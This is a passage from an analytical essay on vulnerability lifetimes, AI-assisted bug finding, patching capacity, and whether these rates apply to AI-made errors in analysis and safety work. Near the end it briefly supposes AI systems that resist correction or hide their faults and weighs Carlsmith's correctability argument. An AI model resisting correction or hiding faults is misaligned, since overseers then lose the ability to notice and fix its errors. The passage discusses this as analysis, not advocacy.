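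In the same article, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck says that Anthropic added 4,613 findings to its public ledger between September and November 2026 but marked only 15 as fixed in that time. He counts 217 fixed in all, compared with the 629 Anthropic reports, but he counted only entries in the ledger. In June, Schneier (2026) had already written in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data", although maintainers' lack of time could also explain why there were so few patches.

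Repair capacity can change, though. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft ran Microsoft's MDASH system on six open-source projects. The system flagged 9,791 possible flaws, but after automatic filtering and checks by security specialists, the maintainers received only 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. They had fixed 55 by 15 November, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. That is more than half, compared with about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic has reported. Six selected projects are a small test, and the checking still took skilled people, but Microsoft and GitHub provided them, so the volunteers didn't have to do that work.

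Faster tools for attackers and defenders need not cancel out. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who multiply around each flaw until defenders find and patch it. If the number of attackers grows at a faster rate than the chance that the flaw is still open shrinks, the expected number of attackers at work grows without limit. In the model, the total number of attacks stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they patch them. AI that speeds up both sides equally can still break this condition by moving the defenders' bottleneck, for example from finding flaws to patching them.

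Faghani's simulation of a company's network, which assumes vulnerabilities are discovered eight times faster, supports spending on repair. Doubling repair capacity brought the risk score to 0.66, while weakening the links between systems by 60% brought it only to 0.83. However, the paper's abstract suggests the opposite ranking for networks with a few central hubs, the kind simulated here. All the inputs are invented, so the size of the difference means little.

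### The case for shorter lifetimes

Bobby Holley of Mozilla makes the boldest forecast in *The zero-days are numbered*, writing that "the defects are finite" and that finding all of them is at last becoming possible. His team has found no kind of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. The team has also seen no bug from the model that an elite researcher couldn't have found, which Holley takes as a sign that better models won't uncover whole new classes of flaw. He reasons that people designed Firefox in separate modules so that they could reason about each one, which limits how complicated its bugs can be.

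In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed, so no later model will ever find as many there. In his view, vulnerability hunters used to examine only a small share of a vast amount of code, and attackers and defenders seldom found the same flaws. AI lets defenders check nearly all of it, which leaves attackers few flaws that defenders don't know about. He expects new code to ship largely free of vulnerabilities once developers run such searches before release. He also expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, because attackers can learn of a flaw from its patch before most users install it.

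Chauvin calls the 70% to 80% his best guess, but one later search seems to suggest it is too high. In June 2026, after Anthropic had searched FFmpeg with Mythos Preview, a start-up called depthfirst reported 21 more flaws in it for about $1,000 of computing, according to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026). If the earlier search had found 75% of the flaws, it must have found at least 63 for 21 to remain. That is possible, since Anthropic had many FFmpeg reports awaiting disclosure, and some of the 21 may have been among them. The 21 flaws may also not be severe, and Chauvin's estimate covers only severe flaws.

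Duplicate findings fit his view better. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, nearly a quarter. The repetition means either that current models are running out of flaws they can find or that many people are running similar models on the same code. In the second case, a better model would still have plenty to find.

Others expect change in the same direction, but with less confidence. Carlini and colleagues, whose employer sells the models, predict that defenders will benefit more than attackers after a "tumultuous" transition. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect defence to win "eventually, probably", especially in phones, browsers and large internet services, which can be patched quickly. They are less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, and think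 a few years of constant hacks could come first.

### The case for longer lifetimes

Few people on the other side predict a particular lifetime. They mostly describe pressures that fit the case where human attention stays fixed. *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), from OpenSSF, an industry group that works on open-source security, draws on a Linux Foundation report to argue that AI coding tools add to security debt, the unrepaired flaws that pile up in software, and to the work of updating components. Zorz's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) reports a similar warning from authors at the ACM, a society for computing professionals, that the tools give maintainers more to review while many projects lack reliable funding. The curl project stopped accepting security reports for all of July 2026 to let its maintainers rest, so researchers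 had to wait to report any flaws they found that month.

In a footnote, Holley gives a reason to doubt his argument that the defects are finite. If AI writes more of a program, the code may become too complicated for people to understand, and the complexity of its bugs could grow as fast as the ability to find them, or faster. His argument depends on people having designed the code to be understood, so it applies to Firefox as it is today but may not apply to a program that agents wrote in a month.

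A more radical argument is that the supply of flaws has no practical limit. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) quotes the researchers Spring and Illari, who conclude from the theory of computation that there is no reason to think undiscovered vulnerabilities are "not essentially unlimited in practice". That theory includes Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). Such results imply that no tool can be guaranteed to find every flaw in every program. They don't show that any particular program has an endless supply, and the slowdown in OpenBSD's reports suggests that at least some of the supply in unchanged code runs low. *Vulnerability Abundance* also constructs a program with infinitely many vulnerabilities, which proves that such programs exist but not that ordinary ones resemble them.

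The two sides are partly talking about different software. Mozilla pays a security team, which could put other work aside and fix hundreds of flaws in a release. In a volunteer library, the same search produces a backlog of unfixed flaws. If both sides are right about their own examples, vulnerability lifetimes will fall in well-funded projects and stay long or grow in the small libraries those projects use, a difference that an average over all software would hide.

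### Whether the rate applies to other errors

AI systems also make mistakes when they write forecasts, analyse data and draft scientific papers. Whether the software curve fits these mistakes depends on how people discover them, but it is a tempting guide because nobody has a comparable curve for them.

| Error | Does ordinary use reveal it? | Is there an exact test? | Does anyone pay people to look? |
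|---|---|---|---|
| A crash in a popular program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vulnerability | Rarely | For many memory errors | Yes |
| A wrong forecast of next week's electricity demand | Yes, within days | Yes, the actual demand | Usually |
| A wrong estimate of what a law achieved | Rarely | No | Seldom |
| A mistaken argument that an AI system is safe | Perhaps only when the system fails | No | Seldom |

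These entries are judgements, but vulnerabilities clearly have advantages that the last two errors lack. One is that people are paid to find them. At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026, researchers earned $1.29 million for 47 new flaws, according to AI Central, and Pesoli and colleagues note that Google paid more than $17 million in rewards in 2025. Attackers also search for vulnerabilities, and their attacks sometimes reveal a flaw that nobody else had found.

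Software also has the advantage of exact tests. Carlini and colleagues use a tool called AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it uses memory illegally. They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that had passed this test, and all were real. No similar test can detect that an analysis used the wrong comparison group. An AI system could still search analyses for mistakes, but people would have to judge each suspected mistake, and even in software the specialists passed along only 1% of the suspected bugs that MDASH flagged.

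Software also has a recorded history, in git and the CVE catalogue. Mistakes in company spreadsheets usually leave no such record, so finding a mistake doesn't help anyone learn how long they last.

If these advantages matter as much as they seem to, the discovery rate for many errors in analysis could be far lower than 0.24 a year. If it were 0.02 and people made 1,000 such errors a year, about 9,060 of the 10,000 errors made over ten years would still be uncorrected at the end, compared with about 3,740 at the software rate. Some would no longer matter because they are in documents nobody consults, such as old sales forecasts, but decisions based on an error can stay in effect after the document falls out of use.

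Many errors are probably found sooner than vulnerabilities because they cause trouble in normal use. As a rough measure, bugs of all kinds in the Linux histories lasted 2.1 years on average, compared with 4.7 years for vulnerabilities, so errors that users can run into seem to last less than half as long. An AI system that orders too much stock for a shop will be caught even sooner, when the extra stock is delivered.

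Software flaws therefore give too pessimistic a picture of errors with quick, visible consequences, and probably too optimistic a picture of errors without them. Bowkis and colleagues were worried about the second kind of error in research on whether AI systems are safe.

### What this does to the argument from correctability

Carlsmith argued that if an AI system won't try to keep its power, it is hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct a problem with it. Software flaws are a fair test of this argument because they don't resist being fixed.

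The evidence on correction mostly supports him. Developers took a median of two days to fix bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported, and the maintainers of Linux took 18 days to repair the iSCSI flaws after 15 years of neglect. Recent failures to correct flaws have come from having too few people or from misjudgements like the one that left PHP's weakness unrepaired from 2024 to 2026. Money and better priorities can reduce such failures, but they would not work on a system that resisted correction.

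The argument is weak where it relies on people noticing errors. Half of the flaws that Alexopoulos and colleagues counted lasted about three years or more, and 30% lasted more than five, in public code that some people were paid to search. Including the flaws that nobody has found yet could only make these figures worse. People do correct undefended errors eventually, but the argument depends on them doing so before serious harm occurs.

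Whether people correct an error depends less on their resistance to change than on how the harm arrives. If an error causes small, frequent losses, people can notice it and correct it easily. Shellshock caused no known harm for most of its 25 years, then became dangerous to a large part of the internet within hours of its disclosure. With an error like that, there are no small losses to warn people. Copies of the same mistake in thousands of projects could all become dangerous on the same day.

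Faults that a system tries to hide should still be harder to find than equally visible accidental ones. People found the xz back door quickly, but the discovery depended too much on luck to be evidence against this.

The remedies that Shah and colleagues recommend for honest mistakes don't work equally well on all of them. Releasing a system in stages helps when early users are likely to run into the mistake. It does little when only a rare or hostile input triggers the mistake, because a thousand careful users would behave much like a million. Finding those errors before they do harm takes people or machines that deliberately try to make the system fail, even when nobody suspects it of hiding anything.
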